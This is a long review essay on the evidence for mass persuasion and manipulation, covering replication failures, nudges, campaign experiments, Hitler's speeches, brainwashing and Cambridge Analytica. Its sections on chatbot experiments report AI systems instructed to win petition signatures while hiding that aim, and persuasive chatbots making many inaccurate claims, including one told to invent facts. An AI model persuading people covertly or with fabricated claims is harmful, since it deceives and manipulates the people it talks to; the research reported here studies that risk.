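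One field trial fits the finding about unexpected messages. In October 2021 researchers spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine on Fox News. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) estimates that the campaign produced about 104,000 extra vaccinations in 1,014 counties, or roughly one per dollar. But if the advertisements had no effect, a gain at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

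### Findings that failed to replicate

The case for premise 3 looked stronger around 2010 than it does now, because psychologists believed in effects that would have made people very easy to manipulate. Many of these were priming effects, in which a word or image changes what people do later without their noticing. In a 1996 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked more slowly down the corridor afterwards. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed people with infrared sensors and found no such slowing. Another team had reported that one glimpse of an American flag shifted people towards the Republicans for up to eight months. Klein and colleagues, who confirmed the framing effect, tested the flag in the same project and found no such shift.

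Estimates of how well nudges work have also fallen. A 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The researchers later failed to reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other scientists showed that it contained fabricated data. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and estimated the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same studies, adjusted for journals' tendency to favour successful results, and got 0.04.

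Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided publication bias by collecting every trial that two large American nudge units had run, published or not. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. The units almost never changed a default, which is probably the strongest kind of nudge, so the 1.4-point figure does not apply to defaults.

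### Emotional appeals against factual ones

*The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) combined 133 samples from 22 countries, with a total of 29,338 people. In each study, some people saw an emotional appeal and others saw a factual appeal for the same thing. Emotional appeals did better by 0.105 standard deviations on average, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

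Results varied widely around that average. In a new study of the same kind, the emotional appeal could plausibly do anywhere from 0.66 standard deviations worse to 0.87 better. Culture explained some of the variation. Emotional appeals did better by about 0.19 in relatively collectivist societies, but the two kinds did equally well in relatively individualist ones such as the United States and Britain, where Adams and his critics were arguing. Ng and colleagues left out stories and metaphors, which mix feeling with information, so their result doesn't cover a skilled storyteller.

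Appealing to strong emotions also risks making a message less persuasive. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) reports, from 26 studies, that more intense appeals made people feel guiltier, but the extra guilt did not make them more likely to agree. The appeals also made people angry, and according to *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), people who are angered by a message tend to be less persuaded by it.

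### Chatbots with eight kinds of instructions

Costello and colleagues could not tell whether their chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs through its evidence or its manner. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tried to separate the two with chatbots that argued for election candidates. Chatbots barred from using facts and evidence persuaded less. But as Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the ban may have made the chatbots worse in general.

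Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, told chatbots what to emphasise instead of banning anything. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for about nine minutes and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, with liberal and conservative positions balanced. For each conversation, the researchers gave the chatbot one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to supply facts and evidence, to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, to appeal to the person's own moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing.

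The instruction to use facts did best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the basic instruction. No other instruction beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points. Appealing to moral values and drawing people out first both did worse than the basic instruction. These results don't support the advice, which some people have taken from Haidt, to speak to people's intuitions. However, none of the eight instructions was purely emotional, although storytelling came closest.

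Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some chatbots information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion. This made the chatbots about 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and under 1 point in every version. Fears about targeted persuasion are based on the idea that a machine can find each person's weak spots, but these chatbots gained very little from the personal information.

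The researchers then counted the checkable claims that the chatbots made. Instructions that led to more claims also made the chatbots more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across the versions tested.

These results are strong evidence against premise 3, but the more persuasive chatbots were less accurate. Fact-checking software, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. The most persuasive set of conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points. In these, the chatbots made 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

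The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one chatbot to make things up, it was no more persuasive than the same chatbot using facts normally. This was a weak test, though, because the chatbot's share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the versions, among chatbots that made the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. A chatbot that tries to produce as many facts as possible probably runs out of accurate ones and starts making false claims.

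Even so, the people in these conversations could not check 22 claims in nine minutes. Petty and colleagues had made a related criticism of Chaiken's experiment in 1981. Someone who ignores the content of the arguments can still notice that there are a lot of them, so the number of arguments can work as a cue. A British voter who thinks "this thing clearly knows its subject" may be reacting to the number of claims in the same way. That voter would still be responding to what looks like good evidence, and the effect would disappear if the voter learned that a third of the claims were wrong. Emotional manipulation is supposed to work regardless of the evidence.

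Newer results are less clear. Chen and colleagues gave the same factual instruction to seven more recent models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, on the minimum wage and on university fees for illegal immigrants. Overall, the instruction made no difference. In the second experiment, it increased the share of people Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over from 17 points to 20, but reduced the share OpenAI's GPT-5 won over from 20 points to 11. Two issues are far fewer than 707, but the result shows that telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

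Chen and colleagues also had a model rate what the chatbots did in 4,790 conversations. People changed their opinions more when the chatbot urged them to act, for instance by calling their state representative, and less when it challenged what they had said. Using sources and numbers made no difference. These are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person has already changed their mind.

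The finding about challenges matches research on ordinary people. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) reports that bombarding someone with facts to prove them wrong was ineffective, and that people who stressed their own political knowledge were the least persuasive. Facts seem to work better when they are offered than when they are used to correct someone, which may be why people who lose arguments conclude that facts are useless. Human persuaders are otherwise a fair comparison for chatbots, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no clear overall difference between the two.

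### From opinions to signatures

All these chatbot experiments measured opinions, while a politician or a charity usually wants people to do something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the campaign. Before the request, participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

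The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight strategies. One aroused empathy and outrage, and another led people to imagine regretting that they had not acted. A third took them through a series of growing commitments, as Freedman and Fraser had done with their road signs. Others helped them plan when and how to sign, told them they were the kind of person who acts on their values, gave facts about the issue, or gave facts about what a signature achieves. The last combined the other seven.

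Facts about the issue again changed opinions the most, but they did worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The combined strategy gained 23.7 points, planning 21.2 and growing commitments 20.6. Across the eight strategies, how much a strategy changed opinions did not predict how many signatures it won. People who said they had learned more also changed their opinions more, but they were no more likely to sign.

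This is the best recent evidence for premise 3, and it supports Cialdini's principles. It supports the manipulation view less than it might, because the conversations won signatures mainly from people who already supported the petition, although they changed opinions mainly among people who did not. Someone who thinks child poverty is a disgrace and signs a petition against it after an emotional conversation is acting on a belief she already held, even if on some definitions the chatbot manipulated her by hiding its purpose.

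The differences between strategies were also small. The worst won more than two-thirds as many signatures as the best. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the choice of technique matters less than getting people into such a conversation at all.

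## Can gifted or charismatic persuaders lead people at will?

If the choice of technique matters little, the person using it might matter more. Premise 4 of the manipulation view requires that the few people Adams called Master Persuaders can reliably sway large numbers of others.

### Hitler's speeches

Most people would name Adolf Hitler as the clearest example. The authorities feared his speeches. After he relaunched the Nazi Party in 1925, Bavaria banned him from speaking in public for two years, and many other German states followed. Attendance at Nazi meetings fell, and the party did badly in state elections. Between the end of the Bavarian ban in March 1927 and the election of March 1933, he appeared in public 455 times, before crowds totalling at least 4.5 million. The party won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928 and more than 37 per cent in July 1932.

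It is hard to tell how much Hitler's speeches contributed to the Nazi Party's rise, because unemployment rose to nearly six million in the same years and the party might have grown just as fast without them. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tried to measure the speeches' effect by comparing places where he spoke with places where he did not.

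Hitler tended to speak in places with many voters and, once he had an aeroplane, an airfield nearby. At some elections he also favoured places where a few votes could win or lose a seat. Simply comparing visited and unvisited places would therefore mix up the effect of a speech with the effects of these differences. So Selb and Munzert estimated how likely each of about 1,000 districts was to get a visit before each election. They used these factors, the earlier Nazi vote, local party membership, Hitler's previous visits and the speeches of Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They then paired each visited district with an unvisited one that had been almost equally likely to get a visit, and dropped visited districts that had no good match. They also excluded unvisited districts close to a speech, because people there might have gone to hear it. They then compared how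 much the Nazi vote had changed since the last election in the two districts of each pair.

Suppose the Nazi vote rose from 18 to 37 per cent in a town where Hitler spoke. If it rose from 17 to 36 per cent in the matching town, both towns gained 19 points and the speech added nothing. If it rose from 17 to only 33 per cent in the matching town, the speech added 3 points.

Most of the effects that Selb and Munzert found were within 1 point of zero, and hardly any were distinguishable from chance. In July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, they did somewhat worse in the districts Hitler had visited than in matching districts he had not. The largest effect was on turnout in 1930, which was 2.4 points lower where he had spoken. The lower turnout seems to have hurt the Communists without helping the Nazis, and it may reflect the violence against opponents that often accompanied Nazi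 events.

The exception was the 1932 presidential election. In the first round, the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, won 49.5 per cent of the vote and Hitler 30.1. Hindenburg then limited campaigning for the runoff to six days and did none himself. Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances, up to five in a day. He lost, but he gained more than two million votes between the rounds, and the places he visited swung towards him more than the matching places he did not visit. Campaign effects usually fade quickly, so speeches in the last six days against a silent opponent had the best chance of affecting the vote. Selb and Munzert also checked whether late speeches had worked better in the other elections, but the results were inconclusive.

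They repeated the analysis in several ways and found no hidden effect. Three or more speeches in a district did no better than one, and rallies of more than 20,000 people did no better than small ones. But nobody recorded who attended, so they could only measure how whole districts voted. They also measured only what Hitler's speeches added to the leaflets, posters and local speakers that the party used everywhere.

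The lack of attendance records limits which claims about Hitler the study can rule out. The average crowd was about 15,000. Suppose a crowd of that size gathers in a district of 100,000 voters and includes 5,000 local voters who do not yet support the party. If the speaker wins over all 5,000, the party gains 5 points, which the study would easily have detected. If he wins over one in ten, it gains half a point, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. So the evidence counts against the claim that Hitler could win over a crowd at will, but he may still have persuaded a modest share of his listeners.

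A second limit is that comparing districts misses anything that raised the Nazi vote everywhere, such as voters across Germany liking what they had heard about Hitler, whether or not he had come to their town. Selb and Munzert think little of his message spread this way before 1933, because the press was mostly hostile and the party's own national paper sold few copies. They also accept that his speeches may have brought in money and members. A leader can be indispensable to a movement because he inspires its organisers, even if he has little effect on strangers in a crowd.

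### Torchlight marches in Hamburg

The Nazis thought that mass events won votes, and in an internal memo of 1932 they claimed that the party's vote had risen most near the site of a rally in Hanover. *Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in Hamburg, where the records are unusually detailed. The party held two big marches there, on 17 and 20 April 1932, with 13,000 people taking part. The second was held by torchlight. The researchers took the routes from police files and newspapers, and used the city's address book to work out how many of each polling station's households lived within 200 metres of a march.

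Before the marches, the Nazi vote was growing no faster at polling stations near the routes than elsewhere. Afterwards, the Nazi vote share was about 1 percentage point higher at a polling station where every household lived near a route than at one where none did, or roughly 13 extra votes at a typical station with 1,300 voters. The gain lasted until at least March 1933, more than 300 days later, far longer than the effect of a typical message in a survey experiment. But the marches explain only a small part of the rise in the city's Nazi vote, which averaged 5.6 points over the same period.

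This is consistent with the study of Hitler's speeches, because an effect of 1 point falls within the range that Selb and Munzert found. An effect of that size is also much easier to detect among a few hundred polling stations in one city than among districts with 41,000 voters on average. Other Nazi activity along the same streets could have produced the gain, since the marches favoured wide streets, where any campaign would want to be seen. The researchers could not rule this out completely, but the similar trends before April make it less likely.

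The marches raised the Nazi vote only in neighbourhoods where the party already had more than about 29 per cent. Where it was weaker, they won no votes on balance and seem to have put some voters off. So the marches strengthened existing opinions rather than leading the people of Hamburg in one direction.

Up to half of the total effect was among people who lived away from the routes. Caprettini and colleagues used the 1918 influenza epidemic to estimate which neighbourhoods had contact with each other. Influenza spreads from person to person, so if deaths in two neighbourhoods had peaked at the same time, their residents probably mixed. Nazi support later spread between the same neighbourhoods. Many of the new voters had therefore probably heard about the party from people they knew, which is very different from being captivated by an orator.

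### Whether professionals know what works

To lead people at will, a persuader has to know in advance what will move them. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether people who work in politics know this. They collected 172 real messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana, cancelling student debt and increasing border security. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the messages came from sources such as voter guides and prominent politicians' social media accounts. An experiment with more than 23,000 people measured how far each message moved opinion compared with a control group that saw no messages.

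The researchers then asked 1,524 people who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the results. About 91 per cent said they were directly involved in developing messages. The professionals and 21,247 members of the public both did barely better than chance. The public also greatly overestimated the messages' effect, and once the researchers allowed for this, the professionals were not meaningfully better than the public. Professionals with long experience or special knowledge of an issue did no better than the rest.

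Stafford points out in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, a commentary on Broockman's work, that political advertisements differ a lot in how well they persuade, so there were differences for the experts to predict. He adds that the experts did not agree with one another, so they did not share even a mistaken rule of thumb.

Experience probably fails to help because campaigners seldom find out whether a message worked. They see the election result, which also depends on the economy, the opponent and many other messages. Adams had the same problem when he credited a nickname with defeating Jeb Bush.

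The study tested only written messages, whereas a good speaker can watch an audience and drop a line that isn't working. Professionals also don't have to rely on instinct. Kalla recommends that campaigns test their messages in survey experiments like this one, and some already do. A campaign that tests 100 messages and uses the best one has a real advantage, but that advantage comes from money and statistics, and anyone can learn the method.

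### Champion debaters against AI

These professionals may not have been very good persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) searched hard for people who were, and gave them strong reasons to try. These people and several leading AI models tried to persuade 6,923 British participants in 18,978 text conversations. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated one of ten policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

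The persuaders came from four groups. The first was a random sample of the public, and the second was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The third was professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The fourth was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The researchers gave the debaters three weeks' notice, paid them to prepare and let them choose the proposals. The best could win £1,000.

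| Persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Skill clearly exists, since the champions moved people almost twice as far as random members of the public with no training did. But individuals within each group differed little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the standard deviation between persuaders at about 0.7 points, so a persuader who was better than 97 per cent of their peers would shift opinion only about 1.4 points further than the average one. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points. Adams's theory requires a few people who persuade far better than everybody else, and the researchers found none in a tournament they held to look for them.

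Training did not produce gifted persuaders either. Forty-three debaters came back for eight hours of training with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but they were on average 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could have been due to chance.

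The AI won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims almost perfectly predicted each group's persuasiveness. Persuaders who said they relied on stories, the other person's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on information. Charm does not seem to have been the AI's advantage, although people found it more pleasant to talk to when it wrote at full length.

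Some of the evidence also supports the manipulation view. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. They were about as likely to think their partner had lied or made things up whether the partner had made many inaccurate claims or few, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. A persuader willing to make up plausible facts quickly could therefore change many people's minds over a short period. These results are probably the best evidence for premise 4.

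Very little of the effect lasted, so anyone who wanted to lead people this way would have to keep talking to them. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true figure could be zero.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £820,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI, using facts about what a donation achieves, raised it by 21.3 pence. A few months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

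All of this happened in writing, between strangers, which put people who persuade through voice or presence at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues note that politicians, salespeople and people the listener already trusts might do better. They also cite experiments in which video persuaded only slightly better than text, so presence probably does not add much in a single encounter. But the debaters were free to choose the proposals, which made everyone's task easier than that of a leader trying to win people over to something they do not already favor.

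### Brainwashing

Prison guards, unlike even a champion debater, can stop their listeners from walking away, sleeping or reading the newspaper. When the Korean War ended in 1953, Americans learned that 23 of their captured soldiers had chosen to go to China instead of returning home, and the *New York Times* called this "living proof that Communist brainwashing does work on some persons". Mistreatment and exhaustion had supposedly destroyed the prisoners' ability to think and left them open to whatever their captors told them.

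The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier disputes this in Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*. About half of one per cent of the roughly 4,400 prisoners went to China, and Mercier thinks that probably none of them had truly been converted. They had collaborated with their captors to get better treatment, or had at least resisted less than the others, and they could expect a court martial at home. One of the prisoners who did return got ten years in jail, and prosecutors sought the death penalty for another.

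That motive does not prove that none of the 23 came to believe in communism. Counting defectors also misses any prisoners who went home with somewhat changed opinions. But even 23 sincere converts would be very few, given that the captors controlled the prisoners' food, sleep and news. The captors did get a good deal of collaboration through threats and favours. A prisoner who signs a statement to get food is acting on a very good reason, and his beliefs need not have changed.

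Mercier adds that American interrogators in the war on terror got more out of suspects by building trust and talking with them than by depriving them of sleep. Tired people may accept the default option on a form because that takes no effort, but exhaustion seems to make them less likely to adopt a new political creed, which takes a lot of effort.

### Persuaders who get caught

Alexander makes a different argument, that very skilled persuasion can sometimes "blur facts around the edges" but do no more than that. He writes that people like Elizabeth Holmes and Sam Bankman-Fried end up in jail because what they said was not true. Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed to have revolutionary blood tests, and Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Alexander makes the same point about Trump, Adams's main example. In early 2026, he notes, Trump had an approval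 rating of 37 per cent and could not make alienating America's allies over Greenland sound plausible to most Americans.

Trump's case fits the evidence from Hamburg quite well. A politician can keep the loyalty of people who already lean his way, repel many of the rest, and still dominate his party with the support of about 37 per cent of the public. Adams's claim that Trump won over some 95 per cent of Republicans can be true even if Trump has no power over the rest of the country.

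Holmes is a more complicated example. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed her company in 2015, but she had founded it 12 years earlier. A jury later convicted her of defrauding investors. She still had almost six years to serve in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) reports that she can leave prison for a halfway house in August 2027.

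The larger problem is that Alexander chose his examples from the people who were caught, because nobody has heard of the others. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many frauds go undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its former clients came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had started earlier. Dyck and colleagues found that this exposed about three times as many frauds as ordinary scrutiny would have, which suggests that ordinary scrutiny catches only about a third of them. The share that escapes may be even higher, since the closer scrutiny probably missed some too. They also estimate that one in ten large public companies in America commits securities fraud, which means misleading investors, in any given year.

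So only a minority of corporate fraudsters are found out, and Alexander's argument is too optimistic as it stands. But most of these fraudsters are not Master Persuaders. A company that hides its losses deceives investors with false figures, which they believe because accounts are usually good evidence.

How long a deception can last also depends on what it is about. A patient whose blood test is wrong may find out within weeks, when another laboratory gives a different result, while a deceived investor may not find out for years. Voters can see whether a politician has built the wall he promised, but they can never see how the economy would have done under his opponent, so he can keep taking credit for the economy as long as they believe him.

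## How much campaigns, advertising and propaganda change

Television advertising takes almost half the budget of a typical campaign for the US Congress, according to a figure quoted in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024). Adams objected to experiments with single messages because real persuaders repeat themselves constantly. Campaigns, cable channels and state radio stations repeat their messages to millions of people, so if anyone can lead the public at will, they should be able to.

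### The magic bullet

Between the world wars, many people thought the mass media could put an opinion into a listener's head much as a gun puts a bullet into a target. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, call this the magic bullet theory, although later scholars doubt that many researchers held it in so simple a form. Its most famous evidence was a radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast in the United States on 30 October 1938 as a series of news flashes about a Martian invasion. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that six million people heard it and that at least a million were badly frightened. Historians have since argued that the panic was much smaller. Even on Cantril's figures, most listeners were not badly frightened, and those who were had often tuned in late and missed the announcement that it was a play.

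The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues ran the first serious test of a campaign's effect on voters during the 1940 presidential election between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. Their data, which an archive released in 1984 as Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet's *Erie County Study, 1940*, cover four groups of about 600 people in one Ohio county. Interviewers questioned one group every month from May to November. They went back to each of the other groups only once, to check whether the monthly interviews were themselves changing people's answers.

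The campaign converted few of them. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld and his colleagues reported that about 8 per cent of the group switched from one party to the other. For 53 per cent, the campaign only reinforced the choice they had already made in May. Another 14 per cent were undecided at first and then chose the party that people of their religion, income and neighbourhood usually supported. The people who followed the campaign most closely had mostly made up their minds already. Voters who changed often credited a conversation with someone they knew. Similarly, Nazi support in Hamburg seems to have spread between neighbourhoods whose residents mixed.

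This finding weakened the magic bullet theory, but the study had no comparison group of voters who missed the campaign. Both parties were campaigning, so two effective campaigns could have cancelled each other out.

In 1962 a market researcher, James Vicary, admitted that he had faked a study that had seemed to revive the magic bullet theory of propaganda. He had announced in 1957 that he had flashed the words "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey for three thousandths of a second at a time, too fast for anyone to read. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he said that soft drink sales had risen by 18 per cent and popcorn sales by 58 per cent over six weeks.

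Scientific American's *A Short History of the Rise, Fall and Rise of Subliminal Messaging* describes experiments on subliminal messages. In one, researchers flashed the words "Hershey's Chocolate" during a lecture, and the students bought no more Hershey's products than usual over the next ten days. In a 2006 experiment, flashing a picture of a brand of iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were thirsty.

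### Experiments in real elections

A campaign can avoid the weakness in Lazarsfeld's study by choosing at random which voters to contact. The other side does not know which voters were chosen, so it cannot cancel out the effect. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, covering letters, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets and advertisements.

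In general elections, campaign contact during the last two months had an average effect of about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier studies was that it won over one voter in 800, and they thought the data could support at most one in 175.

Few earlier studies had measured the effect of conversations precisely, though a conversation ought to work better than a letter. So Kalla and Broockman worked with an organisation that sends canvassers from door to door. In most of their new studies, voters filled in a long survey on many subjects, canvassers visited them and talked about either the election or something unrelated, and the voters later took another survey. In the experiments that measured opinion within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction. The true effect was probably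 within about 2 percentage points of zero.

The canvassers' organisation had shown it could persuade voters when it raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. All the candidates in a primary belong to one party, so voters cannot use the party label to choose between them. Letters and visits also raised support by about 3 points on average in ballot measure campaigns, where voters decide a question and no party label appears.

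Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions in general elections. One is contact long before the vote, which often works, but its effect does not last. The table shows effects in percentage points from three campaigns that made this comparison.

| | Early contact, early survey | Early contact, later survey | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 (could be chance) |
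| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | No effect found |
| Doorstep visits, Ohio senator | 6 | 0 | −0.8 (could be chance) |

The effect of the television advertisements was gone within a week.

The other exception occurs when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and a campaign works hard to find the voters who would object to it. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find people who supported abortion rights, then wrote to them about the Republican senator's record on the issue. The letters moved votes by about 4 points. They worked by telling people a fact about an issue they already cared about, which is not what the manipulation view predicts.

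Kalla and Broockman think that voters in a general election have usually heard the main arguments from the news by the autumn, and that the party label settles most of what is left. They found zero effect from one more letter or visit on top of everything else. This does not show that a candidate's policies or news coverage make no difference, and they had little evidence on television advertising.

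### Testing advertisements

The evidence on television advertising has become much better since then. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed some people that week's most important campaign advertisements and the rest an advertisement for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

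Coppock, Hill and Vavreck then checked whether the small average concealed a few very effective advertisements among many useless ones. They found very little variation. Attacks worked no better than praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally. A few of the 59 results looked dramatic, but only about as many as chance would produce in samples of this size. If journals had published only those few, theorists would have tried to explain why these advertisements worked and the others failed.

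Hewitt and colleagues had data from more than 500,000 people, so they could detect smaller differences. They analysed every relevant experiment that one testing company, Swayable, had run for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, so no failures were left out. The 146 experiments covered 617 advertisements. On average, one viewing raised support by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

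The advertisements' effects typically differed by about half of these averages, so advertisements 50 per cent more effective than average were common. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants record features such as whether each advertisement was angry or enthusiastic, gave facts, attacked the opponent or used ordinary people. A feature that went with success in one year usually did not in another, so these features were little help in picking out the better advertisements in advance. This fits the finding that professionals do barely better than chance at predicting which messages will work.

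Testing advertisements does work, however. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that make several advertisements, try them on volunteers and broadcast the best. They took from earlier research a price of $200 per vote for untested television advertising, so $1 million would win 5,000 votes. Testing added about 1,600 more. With $5 million, testing added about 15,200 votes to the 25,000 expected without it. The simulation assumes that advertisements which do better in a survey do better on television by the same proportion, which nobody has properly checked. If the assumption holds, rich campaigns gain the most, since they can afford to test more advertisements and show the best one to more people.

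### From an effect to votes

Much of an effect measured in a survey disappears by the time of an election, as the 1.2-point figure for 2020 illustrates. Suppose two million people vote in a Senate race, and a candidate's advertisement raises her support by 1.2 points among people who have just watched it. If every voter watched it just before voting, she would gain 24,000 votes.

Many voters will never see it. If 40 per cent do, the gain falls to 9,600 votes. If they watch it ten days before voting and a third of the effect survives, as in the less durable of the cases that Coppock reviewed, 3,200 votes are left. That is 0.16 per cent of the total, though her lead grows by 6,400 if all of these people would otherwise have voted for her opponent.

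If she had tested her advertisements and found one 50 per cent better, she would gain 4,800 votes. Her opponent is advertising too, and if his campaign is as good and as well funded as hers, neither gains anything.

### Targeting by personality

Averages like these don't rule out that campaigns could do far better by sending each voter a message that suits their personality. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 election, advertised this kind of targeting. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it could predict the personality of every adult in America. In 2018 newspapers revealed that it had used data from millions of Facebook accounts without the owners' knowledge, and many people concluded that it had manipulated voters into electing Trump.

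The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data law, searched 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and reported to Parliament in October 2020. The Facebook data came from a Cambridge academic, Aleksandr Kogan, who had built a personality quiz that about 300,000 people took. The quiz also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook estimated that it reached up to 87 million people in total. Kogan used what people had "liked" to predict their personalities, and passed on data about some 30 million American voters.

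The company advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The company's largest files held about 50 facts each on 160 million voters, and about 500 facts on their habits as consumers. It mostly used standard methods from free software. Its predictions were somewhat accurate for people whose data had gone into the models, but probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff also doubted the predictions, and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The ICO could not work out whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data.

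Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that Brexit supporters were presenting this letter as a general acquittal, when it was a limited reply to questions from a parliamentary committee. The letter did not clear the company. The ICO had already prosecuted its parent firm, and Nix was banned from running companies for seven years. The ICO was investigating how the company handled data, not whether its advertisements worked, so the letter is good evidence that Cambridge Analytica oversold itself but weak evidence about targeting in general.

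Experiments provide better evidence. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) matched Facebook advertisements for beauty products to people's likely personality, for example by showing extraverts a party scene. Matched advertisements led to up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched ones. But the first campaign reached more than three million people and sold to only 390, so even a large percentage gain meant few extra customers. Other researchers pointed out that Facebook's software chooses who sees each advertisement, so the groups being compared were not truly random.

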